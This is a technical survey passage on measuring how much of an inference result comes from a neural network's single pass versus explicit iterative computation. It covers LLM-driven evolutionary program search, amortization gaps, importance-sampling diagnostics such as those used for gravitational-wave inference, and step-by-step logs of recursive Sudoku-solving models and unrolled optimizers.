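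Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, tested whether evolutionary search is necessary. In their four tasks, a model wrote rules for packing items into bins (on two datasets), planning tours, and building a certain kind of mathematical set. The baseline without evolution gave the model the same starting program up to 100,000 times, asking for a new one each time. The simplest evolutionary version showed the model the best program so far, asked for another, and kept whichever scored higher.

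With GPT-3.5, the top 1% and top 5% of programs from 500 requests to the simple evolutionary version were better on average than those from 100,000 independent requests. This comparison favors evolution, because its later programs are all variations on a good one, while a user needs only the single best program. But the best independent samples also improved very little as the number of requests grew, so the conclusion probably holds.

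Changing the model had little effect without evolution. After 10,000 independent requests, the best programs from eight models, ranging from a 6.7-billion-parameter open model to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were between 4.2% and 4.6% worse than the best known results. Only UniXcoder, a much smaller and older model, did clearly worse, at 9.2%. In the evolutionary methods, however, the choice of model made a large difference on three of the four tasks. This hints that a better model helps more inside a loop that builds on its proposals. The comparison is only rough, because the first result averages over the tasks and the second treats them separately. The benchmark also leaves out conventional genetic programming, which changes programs by random edits and would be the closest equivalent of a random network.

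Later studies with stronger models mostly agree that feedback helps when the number of proposals is equal:

- *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares a full evolutionary method, a plain one and repeated prompting without evolution on AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems. The full method had the best average results on all of them. In one problem, packing 26 circles into a square, plain evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it.
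- *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives each method 64 proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that control mobile networks. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs.
- *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares evolutionary search with choosing the best of 80, 160 or 240 independent proposals from GPT-5, on a task that involves training a small language model. The two methods started level, and evolution was ahead from the second batch of 80 onwards.

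The evaluator's scores can affect the search by determining which programs go into the model's prompt and by appearing there as numbers. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tests these effects separately in an AlphaEvolve-style loop. One version put the best programs in the prompt without their scores, and another put in randomly chosen earlier programs with their scores. Performance collapsed with the random programs, so the loop depends mainly on selecting good examples. The numbers appear to help the model little, since they measure how good a program is but don't explain why. The stated objective therefore steers the search through selection, while the language model determines how each program changes. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) applies the two-by-two design to the same question, varying whether new programs inherit from earlier ones and whether the model receives feedback, with ten runs for each combination.

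Gideoni, Risi and Gal found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) that two simple methods matched or beat popular evolutionary systems at finding mathematical bounds, designing software around language models, writing optimization heuristics and competing in machine-learning contests. They conclude that the setup around the search matters more than the search procedure. Zhang and colleagues had already found that their one-program method was competitive with three more complex ones on three of the four tasks. The benefit of evolution seems to come mostly from building on good programs.

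The size of that benefit also depends on how researchers count the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, varying both the number of independent starts and the number of steps after each start. On one task, the strategy that did worst with one start did best with forty. Many researchers don't compare their systems with random search on an equal budget. *Lineage Is Memory* cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that revise their own code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which had that comparison.

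Methods that make the same number of proposals may still use different amounts of compute, because a prompt that contains earlier programs is longer and takes more compute to process than a fresh request. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) therefore repeats the comparison with independent sampling at equal token use. The paper also reports rerunning the candidate programs to check their scores. On one task, this check eliminated a reported fivefold improvement and the ranking of strategies based on it.

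## Measuring a network's single-pass error against a known probability distribution

Replacing a network shows how much a system depends on it, but only relative to the replacement. Probabilistic inference allows a more direct measurement because the prior and likelihood determine the correct answer, independent of any network or loop. An experimenter can therefore measure the error of a single forward pass against that answer.

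Suppose a machine has stopped because one of three parts, A, B or C, has failed. Part A causes 50% of failures, B 30% and C 20%. These figures are the *prior*. Before it stopped, the machine made a grinding noise, which happens in 10% of A's failures, 50% of B's and 50% of C's. These figures are the *likelihoods*. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.05 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C. Their sum, 0.30, is the *evidence*, the probability that a failing machine makes this noise. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the *posterior*, the probability that each part failed, given the noise: 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C.

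With many continuous unknowns, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution, so people approximate the posterior. In small problems they can still compare the approximation with the true posterior. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) does this for a problem with two unknowns, where numerical integration gives the posterior almost exactly.

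### The evidence lower bound

*Variational inference* turns the approximation into an optimization problem. It searches a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, for the member q closest to the posterior. Write x for the data and z for the unknowns. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q(z)/p(z|x)) over values of z drawn from q. Calculating it directly would require the posterior, but the definition rearranges to

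log p(x) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior),

where L(q) is the average under q of log p(x, z) − log q(z). The KL divergence is never negative, so L(q) cannot exceed the log of the evidence. Its name is therefore the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Anyone who has the prior, the likelihood and q can estimate it. The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so any increase in L(q) reduces the distance to the posterior by the same amount. A loop that increases L(q) thus has a stated objective in the full sense.

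If a network gives the three parts probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, L(q) is −1.508. The natural log of 0.30 is −1.204, so the network's error is the difference, 0.304 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

### Splitting the error in two

Let q* be the member of the family with the highest L. Adding and subtracting L(q*) splits the error into

log p(x) − L(q) = [log p(x) − L(q*)] + [L(q*) − L(q)].

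The first bracket is the *approximation gap*, the error that remains even with the best member of the family. The second is the *amortization gap*, which arises because one network has to serve every input and misses the best member for this one. Suppose the network in the example can only choose a probability for A and must split the rest equally between B and C. Its best possible answer gives A about 17% and has an error of 0.017 nats, which is the approximation gap. The remaining 0.287 nats of the network's error are the amortization gap. A loop that adjusted the probability of A for this machine could remove the 0.287 nats but not the 0.017.

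Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks. The decoder defines the likelihood by turning a short vector z into a probability for every pixel of an image. The encoder takes an image and outputs q, an approximate posterior over the vectors that could have produced it, in a single pass. Cremer and colleagues trained models with two families of distributions, simple bell curves and a more flexible family that can take on other shapes:

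| Images | Family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Amortization share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Simple | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 49% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Simple | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 73% |
| Simplified color photos (CIFAR) | Simple | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |
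| Simplified color photos (CIFAR) | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 96% |

On the harder images, most of the error comes from the single pass. To find q*, the researchers optimized L separately for each image until it stopped improving. They started from the prior, but starting from the network's output would give the same gap if both searches reached the same maximum. Stopping the search too early underestimates the amortization gap and overestimates the approximation gap. Errors in estimating log p(x) affect only the approximation gap, because log p(x) cancels out of the amortization gap.

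The amortization gap depends on the particular network. A larger encoder reduced it from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on the clothing images. In another test, Cremer and colleagues trained very simple encoders for a fixed decoder. Switching from a simple family of distributions to a flexible one cut the approximation gap by about 1.5 nats and the amortization gap from 43.22 to 12.86 nats. The parameters that make the family flexible evidently also give the network extra capacity, so a gain that researchers credit to a better family may come from a better encoder.

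These figures all come from training images. On new clothing images, the larger encoder overfitted, so its single-pass answers were worse than those of a smaller encoder with a flexible family. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity for this reason. A loop may therefore have more work left to do on new inputs than on training images.

The target can also change during training, because the decoder learns alongside the encoder. Cremer and colleagues found that decoders trained with the simple family had true posteriors closer to that family. A small gap can therefore result from training having made the inference problem easier, rather than from the encoder having learned to solve hard ones.

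This can't happen when mathematics alone determines the posterior, as in the Gaussian-process model studied in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026). An encoder that averages features over n observations loses information about how uncertain the answer should be, and the part of the amortization gap caused by this loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. Averaging products of features as well improves the rate to 1/n². In experiments, the exponents were −0.81 for the first encoder and −1.75 for the second. Longer training would not remove the first encoder's error, because the lost information never reaches its output.

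### Letting a loop close the gap

A loop can start from the encoder's output and take gradient steps that increase L for the input at hand. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, trained the encoder and decoder together with up to 20 of these steps. On a collection of questions from Yahoo, an ordinary variational autoencoder had a perplexity of 62.5 (lower is better). The new model scored 60.4 with 20 steps at test time and 62.0 with none. Of the 2.1-point gain, 0.5 points come from training with the loop and 1.6 from running it at test time. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, by contrast, most of the gain came from training. The Yahoo perplexities are upper bounds calculated from L, so they depend on the error in q as well as the quality of the decoder.

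When Kim and colleagues also discarded the encoder and started the loop at random, the loop needed more steps to reach its best result. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026), which is about recovering the rules that generate a fractal image, uses an especially clean version of this control. The random start and the network's start get the same objective, optimizer and number of steps, so any difference in the result comes from the starting point.

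Training can also shift work from the network to the loop. When Kim and colleagues did not cap the size of the gradients, the model came to rely too heavily on refinement and the encoder produced poor starting points. They treated this as a failure, which it is if the goal is speed, but it suggests that designers have some control over how much of the optimization happens in readable code.

*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) uses a network to perform each update in the loop. At each step, the network receives the current estimate and the gradient of L, and outputs a new estimate. An ordinary encoder is roughly the special case with one step. On MNIST, the learned loop, trained with 16 steps, reached better values of L than conventional optimizers in fewer steps, and stayed stable for hundreds more. Researchers can still calculate L after every step, even though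 they can't read the learned update rule.

On a collection of news articles, the learned loop lowered perplexity from 323 to 285 compared with a single-pass encoder. On MNIST, the improvement was only 0.30 nats, from 84.14 to 83.84. Because the decoders had the same architecture, Marino and colleagues attribute such gains to better inference. But the decoders' weights differed, so the two models were approximating different posteriors. Cremer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the decoder fixed in their comparison.

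Newer methods shift work in both directions between the network and explicit iteration. *ELPAC* (2026), a model that estimates the stage and subtype of a patient's disease, freezes everything the patients share and refines each patient's estimate with 1 to 50 gradient steps. The estimated stages improved at every number of steps, while the subtypes stayed stable. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) reduces the gap within one pass by letting a second network adjust the encoder for each input. *Fast and Robust Likelihood-Guided Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) trains a network to replace the variational optimization that an existing method runs at every step of a longer loop. This makes the method faster but moves a readable computation into the network's weights.

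### Importance weights and effective sample size

Refinement improves q. *Importance sampling* leaves q alone and corrects the samples drawn from it. Each sample z_i gets the weight

w_i = prior(z_i) × likelihood(z_i) / q(z_i),

which is large where the network's probability is too low and small where it is too high. If q equals the posterior, all the weights are equal. The *effective sample size* measures how far they are from that:

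n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

Take four samples from the network that gave the machine's parts 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and suppose they come out as A, A, B and C. Their weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. The weights sum to 1.2 and their squares to 0.54, so n_eff is 1.44/0.54, or about 2.7. The *sample efficiency*, n_eff divided by the number of samples, is 67%. Each part's share of the total weight is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, which is the true posterior. The average weight is 0.30, the true evidence. (Real samples would match these values only approximately.)

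The efficiency ε also limits how much information the network's answer can lack. With enough samples, the KL divergence from the posterior to q, this time averaged over the posterior, is at most log(1/ε). At an efficiency of 12.5%, the network's answer therefore lacks at most 3 bits.

Small errors in many unknowns quickly lower the efficiency. If 15 independent unknowns would each give an efficiency of 90% alone, together they give 0.9^15, or 21%. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a network with low efficiency may still describe each unknown well on its own.

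A few huge weights can make n_eff unreliable. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) therefore fits a standard heavy-tailed curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the largest weights. Its shape parameter k describes how slowly large weights become rare: for positive k and large w, the chance of a weight above w falls roughly as w^(−1/k). Below k = 0.5, the weights have finite variance. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the method still works in practice because it replaces the largest weights with values the curve predicts. Above 0.7, the number of samples needed quickly becomes impractical. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) applies the same diagnostic to variational inference. With 2,000 samples, its rule fits the curve to the 134 largest weights.

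### Checking a network on gravitational waves

The best-known use of these weights is in Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*. The signal from two merging black holes depends on 15 unknowns, including their masses, spins and position in the sky. A network called DINGO, trained on simulated signals, proposes samples from the posterior, typically within a minute. Ordinary code then calculates a weight for each of 100,000 samples, which takes up to an hour with one model of the waves and about ten hours with a slower one.

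For one event, GW151012, Dax and colleagues compared the results with those of a conventional Monte Carlo sampler. Reweighting reduced the average difference across the unknowns from 0.0090 to 0.0007 nats, and the largest from 0.0534 to 0.0022. Specialists regard two posteriors as indistinguishable when the largest difference is at most 0.002. The sample efficiency was 12.5%.

Across 42 events, the median efficiency was 10.9% with the wave model that needs less computation and 4.4% with the other. By the bound above, a typical proposal lacked at most about 3.2 and 4.5 bits respectively. These figures reflect readable code as well as the network. DINGO often failed to learn one unknown, the phase of the wave, and returned its prior, so Dax and colleagues calculated the phase for each sample from the likelihood on a grid of 5,001 values. Without this step, the efficiency would have been much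 lower.

The weights also made failures visible. Efficiency was at most 0.4% for an event with a burst of detector noise and, possibly, an unusual orbit that neither wave model describes well. It was about 0.01% for signals the experimenters had altered to mislead the network, and about 0.001%, equivalent to one effective sample in 100,000, for a noise burst with no signal.

Correction can still work when the efficiency is low. *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) reports on a similar network's worst test case, in which the error in the mass was 0.355 bits. Weighting the network's million samples reduced the error to about 0.01 bits, at an efficiency of 0.2%. Drawing the samples took 80 seconds, and explicitly calculating their weights took about 12 hours of processor time.

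### Using the network only when it passes

Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, built a procedure that decides for each dataset how much explicit computation to add. It first checks whether the dataset resembles the simulated ones used in training, and accepts the network's answer if it does. Otherwise it calculates importance weights and accepts the corrected answer if k is at most 0.7. Datasets that fail this test go to a Monte Carlo sampler, which starts from the network's samples and runs until its many chains agree. The four test problems were settled at very different stages:

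| Problem | Datasets | Network alone | After weighting | After Monte Carlo | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Regression with yes/no outcomes | 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

The "network alone" column does not measure the network's accuracy, because the first check uses only the data. Its threshold rejects the most unusual 5% of training datasets. The regression datasets came from the same source as the training data, so about 95% would have passed with any network. Li and colleagues say that typical data do not guarantee a good posterior. They compared up to 100 accepted answers per problem with reference results and found most of them good, though less accurate than the answers from the later stages.

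The second stage is more informative because it tests the network's answer. Weighting was enough for 75%, 88%, 93% and 55% of the datasets that reached this stage, in the order of the table. For those datasets, the network's answer was close enough for weighting to correct, even though the first check had flagged the data. Measuring the network would mean sending every dataset through this stage, which Li and colleagues recommend when accuracy is critical.

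In the decision problem, the Monte Carlo loop handled 4.5% of the datasets but took 80% of the total computing time. The whole workflow was still about 15 times faster than running the sampler on every dataset. In two of the four problems, chains started from the network's rejected samples settled sooner than chains started from random points.

Other hybrids put the network inside the sampler or refine its answer for one dataset. In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026), a sampler updates some unknowns with exact methods and others with draws from trained networks. It uses the networks' draws without correcting them, so running it longer does not remove their errors. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) starts from a network's rough posterior and runs a sampler that favors parameters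 whose simulations resemble the observed data. The sampler compares simulated and observed data using summaries that a network also learned, so it cannot recover information the summaries leave out.

### Regions the network never proposes

Suppose another network gives the machine's parts probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The weight is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for A and 0.15/0.75 = 0.2 for B. The weights are equal and the efficiency is 100%, yet the network has left out C, which has a third of the true probability. The estimated evidence is 0.20 instead of 0.30, but nobody would notice the error without another way to calculate the evidence. If the network gave C a probability of 0.001, a single draw of C would have a weight of 100 and reveal the error, but a run of 1,000 samples would have a 37% chance of containing no such draw. Pareto k can miss the same error because it depends on the weights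 of samples the network proposed.

The training objective affects how likely q is to miss part of the posterior. Leaving out C adds only 0.405 nats to the KL divergence that variational inference minimizes. Dax and colleagues train DINGO on the KL divergence in the other direction, which is infinite if q is zero anywhere the posterior is not, so they expect it to cover the whole posterior. But training minimizes an average over simulated signals, which gives less assurance of coverage for an unusual real signal. For GW151012, they also built a second proposal from a conventional sampler's output. The two estimates of the log evidence differed by 0.01, which is within their uncertainty, though Dax and colleagues note that the two tests are not fully independent. A long Monte Carlo run is another check, but it is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, so a finite run can also miss regions.

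A small amortization gap or a high efficiency shows that the network left little for a loop to improve, but not how the network computed its output. One encoder might apply rules of thumb stored during training, while another carries out something like Marino's refinement across its layers. If both output the same q, every measurement in this section gives them the same score.

Such a score still constrains the network more than a solved Sudoku does, because a prior and a likelihood determine only one posterior. The Scientist AI design also relies on this uniqueness. But for most questions people would ask such a system, ordinary code cannot calculate a likelihood, so they could not use importance weights to check its answers.

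## Recording whether each step improves the stated objective

To see what a loop does between its first and last answers, an experimenter logs the value of the stated objective and the decoded answer after every step, separately for each input. For the Sudoku solver, the log would be a sequence of grids, each with its number of violations, E. For a learned loop, the log can also include how far the hidden state moves at each step.

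With a learned update rule, we don't know in advance whether E should ever rise, as we would with a loop written by hand, so the log is the first evidence of whether the rule's steps improve E at all.

An average over many inputs can't replace the individual logs. Suppose a smooth version of E starts at 10 for each of a thousand puzzles. In one system, each step reduces E by a tenth for every puzzle. In another, E stays at 10 for each puzzle until it drops to 0 in a single step, and this happens to a tenth of the unsolved puzzles at each step. The average after t steps is 10 × 0.9^t in both systems. Over 16 steps, the largest single step accounts for about 12% of each puzzle's improvement in the first system and all of a solved puzzle's improvement in the second.

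### Plateaus and sudden solutions

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) behaves much more like the second system. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) studied it on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles of which it solves about 55%. After every round of refinement, the study recorded the loss, which measures how far the predicted digits are from the known solution. The average loss over all test puzzles fell smoothly. But on a single puzzle, the loss typically dropped quickly to a fairly low value and stayed there for many rounds, then either fell to zero almost at once or never reached zero.

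Ren and Liu also projected the hidden states onto two dimensions and found four types of trajectory:

- The model finds the solution within the first few rounds.
- The state lingers in one place for many rounds, then leaps away and reaches the solution immediately.
- The state wanders or oscillates without finding anything.
- The state settles at a fixed point, where further rounds no longer change it, but the decoded grid is wrong.

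To understand the wrong fixed points, Ren and Liu counted surplus digits in every row, column and box, which gives the same number as E on a completed grid. In the example they examined, the wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count. E rose slightly and then fell to zero along the straight line from that point to the correct fixed point. A loop that could only reduce E could not follow that line, just as the single-cell Sudoku loop could not repair two swapped digits. Ren and Liu suggest that HRM may be implicitly minimizing something like E, but they say it is too early to conclude that it runs an optimization algorithm on it.

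Their results on very easy puzzles count against that idea. They blanked out a single row, or even a single cell, in completed grids, and HRM kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Often it solved the puzzle in the first rounds and then changed to a wrong answer, whereas a loop that minimized E would have stayed at E = 0. Sometimes it never filled in the one missing digit correctly.

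Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles. Adding copies of those puzzles with some of the blanks filled in removed the failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 54.5% to 59.9%. The original model never abandoned a correct answer on the hard test puzzles, so logs from those puzzles alone would not have shown the problem.

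They conclude that HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning. On this view, extra rounds give the model more chances to hit on a good hidden state, and most rounds make no real progress. As evidence, they show that other ways of adding attempts also help. A majority vote over nine copies of each puzzle, with the digits renamed, raised accuracy from 54.5% to 73.2%. A vote among ten checkpoints from the same training run gave 64.7%. Combining both methods with the easier training puzzles gave 96.9%.

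The sudden solutions are well documented, but "guessing" is only one explanation for them. A conventional backtracking solver also shows no correct grid until it succeeds, and extra attempts help many local searches that get stuck. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a separate mechanistic study, describes HRM as refining iteratively in its hidden state.

The answers decoded at intermediate steps give some idea of what happens on a plateau. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, found that several recursive models spend long periods near states that decode to almost correct answers. In Sudoku, these are grids with a few repeated digits, and in mazes, paths into dead ends. Models that moved through more candidate answers on the way to a solution were also more sensitive to small changes in the starting state. This looks more like trying out plausible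 answers than wandering at random, though it doesn't show how the network chooses the next one.

### When the hidden state moves

A wrong answer at the last step may only mean that the loop needed more steps. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved at least once rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in a version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% in a version without it. Both versions eventually solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles they had failed at step 16. A third checkpoint solved 43% of its failures.

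Krishna and colleagues aligned the logs at each puzzle's first correct answer to avoid averaging over puzzles at different stages. Among the puzzles that the attention version solved late, the part of the hidden state that holds the answer changed by a median of 24% in the step before the solution and 88% in the solving step, then changed very little afterwards. For 99.3% of these puzzles, the solving step brought the largest change up to that point. At step 16, the puzzles that the model would later solve looked much like those it would never solve.

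The puzzles this version never solved were rated slightly easier than those it solved within 16 steps, with median ratings of 20 and 27. The rating counts how often a conventional solver has to backtrack, so the puzzles that are hard for the network don't match those that are hard for an ordinary backtracking search.

Movement of the hidden state is a useful signal, but it doesn't measure progress. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives examples of states that have nearly stopped moving at a wrong answer, and of states that keep moving while the decoded answer is right.

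Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, explain one source of useless movement. Near a solution, the hidden states of HRM and a related model oscillate, and the slowest part of the oscillation determines when the whole state settles. A component that shrinks by a factor r at each step takes about

log(1/δ) / (−log r)

steps to shrink to a fraction δ of its initial size. Shrinking a thousandfold takes about 135 steps if r is 0.95, but only 20 if r is 0.7. In the related model, Park and Rusch removed the slow component once, close to the solution, and then let the unmodified network continue. The state settled sooner and the decoded answer stayed the same. When they suppressed the oscillation throughout the earlier steps, however, the model solved fewer puzzles. The same kind of movement can thus be part of the computation at one stage and irrelevant at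 another.

### Refinement or fresh attempts

More steps can help by building on earlier progress or by giving the loop another chance to reach a better answer. *Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) separates these two effects in TRM, which keeps an answer state that it decodes into the grid and a reasoning state that it never decodes. After the standard 16 steps, a learned halting score determines whether the grid is accepted. Each rejected puzzle then gets up to 16 retries of 16 steps each.

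A retry can continue from the failed run or start from the beginning. Because TRM is deterministic, an unchanged restart would repeat the failure, so Illouz replaced one of the two states with random values in the cells the model has to fill (*resampling*). The tests used Sudoku-Extreme, where the standard run failed on 141 of 1,000 puzzles, and five puzzle types from Pencil Puzzle Bench, where it failed on 96 of 308.

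| Type of retry | Failures recovered, Sudoku-Extreme | Failures recovered, Pencil Puzzle Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 73.8% | 15.6% |
| Continue, resample the reasoning state | 74% | 19% |
| Continue, resample the answer state | 89% | 34% |
| Restart, resample the answer state | 88% | 40% |

On Sudoku, running the loop longer fixes three-quarters of its failures (first row), but restarting, which discards everything in the failed run, fixes even more. The first row is therefore not strong evidence of refinement, since a new random start helped more than whatever progress the failed runs had made. When Illouz resampled the answer state in both cases, continuing and restarting did about equally well after 16 retries. After 64 retries, continuing was slightly better on Sudoku (98% against 96%) and clearly worse on the other benchmark (45% against 54%).

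When runs continued unchanged, the first retry solved 38 of the 140 rejected Sudokus. If every retry had independently had the same chance on every puzzle, 16 retries would have solved about 139, but they solved 104. This could be because some puzzles are much harder for this network, because a continued run keeps making the same mistake, or both. Resampling the answer state raised the total to 125, so repeated mistakes explain at least part of the shortfall.

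Most of the gain from retries on Sudoku therefore seems to come from fresh attempts plus selection. But a successful restart still takes up to 16 steps, and those steps may refine an answer.

The failure also persisted mainly in the answer state. When the reasoning state was resampled, the network largely recomputed it from the puzzle and the answer state within one step. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) describes an earlier method that escapes wrong answers by adding noise to the reasoning state at every step. With 64 retries under Illouz's procedure, this method recovered 85% of the Sudoku failures and 33% of the others, while restarts that resample the answer state recovered 96% and 54%.

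Fresh attempts are only useful if something picks out the good ones. Here a learned halting score does this. It rejected 140 of the 141 wrong Sudoku grids and none of the correct ones, but it accepted 12.5% of the failures on the other benchmark. In *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, Zhao and Tang (2026) instead used a score built from each puzzle's rules to choose among 128 candidates from another recursive network. This raised accuracy from 89.3% for a single run to 98.8% on Sudoku, and from 89.1% to 99.3% on mazes. On both, the score selected a correct answer whenever the candidates included one. Readers can inspect how this system selects an answer, although the network still produces every candidate.

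Their maze results also show why the log should include correctness as well as the objective. The average score of the selected paths improved smoothly over most of the range from 1 to 64 steps, but accuracy fell from 99.9% at 16 steps to 99.3% at 64.

### Networks built from the steps of an optimizer

HRM and TRM were never meant to follow a particular algorithm. An *unrolled optimizer* is. Its designer takes an iterative solver, such as gradient descent, and turns each step into a network layer with learned parameters. A typical layer computes

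y_l = y_(l−1) − N_l(y_(l−1), x),

where x is the problem, y_l is the estimate after layer l, and the network N_l takes the place of the gradient step. Because of this structure, people often regard such networks as easier to interpret than ordinary ones.

Structuring a network's layers like solver steps does not make them behave like solver steps. In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) trained an unrolled network to solve least-squares problems, which have a smooth, convex objective, so gradient descent moves steadily towards the minimum. The unrolled network's estimates moved in random and even opposite directions, then jumped close to the minimum in the last one or two layers. When they added noise after the third layer, the network's final answer was further from the minimum than its starting point, whereas gradient descent recovered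 from the same disturbance.

This behavior makes sense because training scored only the final output, not the intermediate estimates. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) reports that unrolled transformers don't improve steadily from layer to layer either.

Hadou and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a constraint to training. In one version, each layer must on average shrink the distance to the known optimum y*:

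average of ‖y_l − y*‖ ≤ (1 − ε) × average of ‖y_(l−1) − y*‖.

Another version applies the same condition to the size of the objective's gradient, so it doesn't require knowing y*. Networks trained this way moved towards the minimum and recovered from added noise. Hadou and colleagues also prove that, for problems like those in training, the estimates keep returning to a region near the optimum.

A constraint on averages still allows individual cases to get worse. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) treats each layer's improvement as guaranteed only with probability 1 − δ, so the chance that all K layers improve can fall as low as (1 − δ)^K. With δ = 5% and 20 layers, that chance can be as low as 36%. The paper shows that the final error can still stay bounded, because later layers reduce the errors from earlier ones.

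An older method called *safeguarding*, which Hadou and colleagues also describe, checks each step during use. If a layer's estimate fails a descent test, the program discards it and takes a step of the classical algorithm instead. This gives a guarantee for the individual case, through code that people can read.

### Following a learned energy

Another way to ensure descent is to train a network to score answers and let the loop follow the slope of that score, usually called an *energy*. Zhao and Tang mention two examples. A 2022 method by Du and colleagues, IREM, reasons by minimizing an energy, and the Energy-Based Transformers of Gladstone and colleagues refine their predictions this way. If E_θ(x, y) is the learned energy of answer y for input x, each step computes

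y ← y − η × (gradient of E_θ with respect to y).

For a small enough step size η, the energy falls at every step, so logging it mainly confirms that the code works. The log doesn't show whether answers with lower energy are better, and a loop can also lower the energy by exploiting errors in the energy function.

Zhao and Tang tested whether lower energy identifies better predictions in a small Energy-Based Transformer for text. They generated eight candidate predictions and chose the one with the lowest energy. This reduced perplexity by only 0.02%, while averaging the eight reduced it by 0.09%. A score based on word sequences in observed text reduced it by 1.74%. The test may understate what the learned energy does, because the model had already used it to refine all eight candidates.

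In some designs, the energy function changes during the run. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) describes a Sudoku network that runs a series of energy minimizations, feeding the answer from each into the next. It outperforms a version ten times larger that runs only one minimization. Because each answer becomes part of the next energy function, energies can be meaningfully compared only within a single minimization. An outside measure such as E could still be compared across the whole run.

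### Starting from other states

Logs are more informative when the experimenter also changes the run. For example, the experimenter can keep the input and weights fixed, start the loop from many different states, and compare the converged outputs. A loop that reaches the same final answer from every starting state is *path independent*. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) links this property to better use of extra computation.

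Starting a hand-written loop from random points instead of the network's proposal directly tests the network's influence. If the loop reaches the same answer either way, the network saved time but did not determine the result. If the answers differ, as they could in the Sudoku with a thousand solutions, the proposal helped determine the result.

HRM fails the test on some puzzles. Ren and Liu started it at many points around a correct and a wrong fixed point. It solved the puzzle in one or two rounds when it started closer to the correct one, but stayed trapped for a long and unpredictable time, or forever, when it started closer to the wrong one. Many of the rounds in an ordinary run therefore go toward getting close to the correct fixed point, and few are needed after that.

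A loop's running time can depend on its starting state even when its final answer doesn't. Lai and colleagues found that tiny changes in the starting state could lengthen a run by orders of magnitude, especially on hard puzzles. They also trained a small network to solve systems of equations and saw this sensitivity develop during training. Early on, most starting states led smoothly to a nearby wrong answer. Later, the wrong answers stopped being stable, and runs began to reach the correct solution, often after a detour past the old wrong answers. As the network learned to solve the problem, the starting state had less effect on the final answer but more effect on the route to it.

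### When the answer is already there

Steady improvement in a log is weak evidence that all the steps were needed, because a loop can release a finished answer gradually, like the network that writes out a solved Sudoku one digit at a time. Suppose a network computes an answer g(x) from the input in a single pass, and every step moves the current estimate a fraction ε of the way towards it:

y_(t+1) = y_t + ε × (g(x) − y_t).

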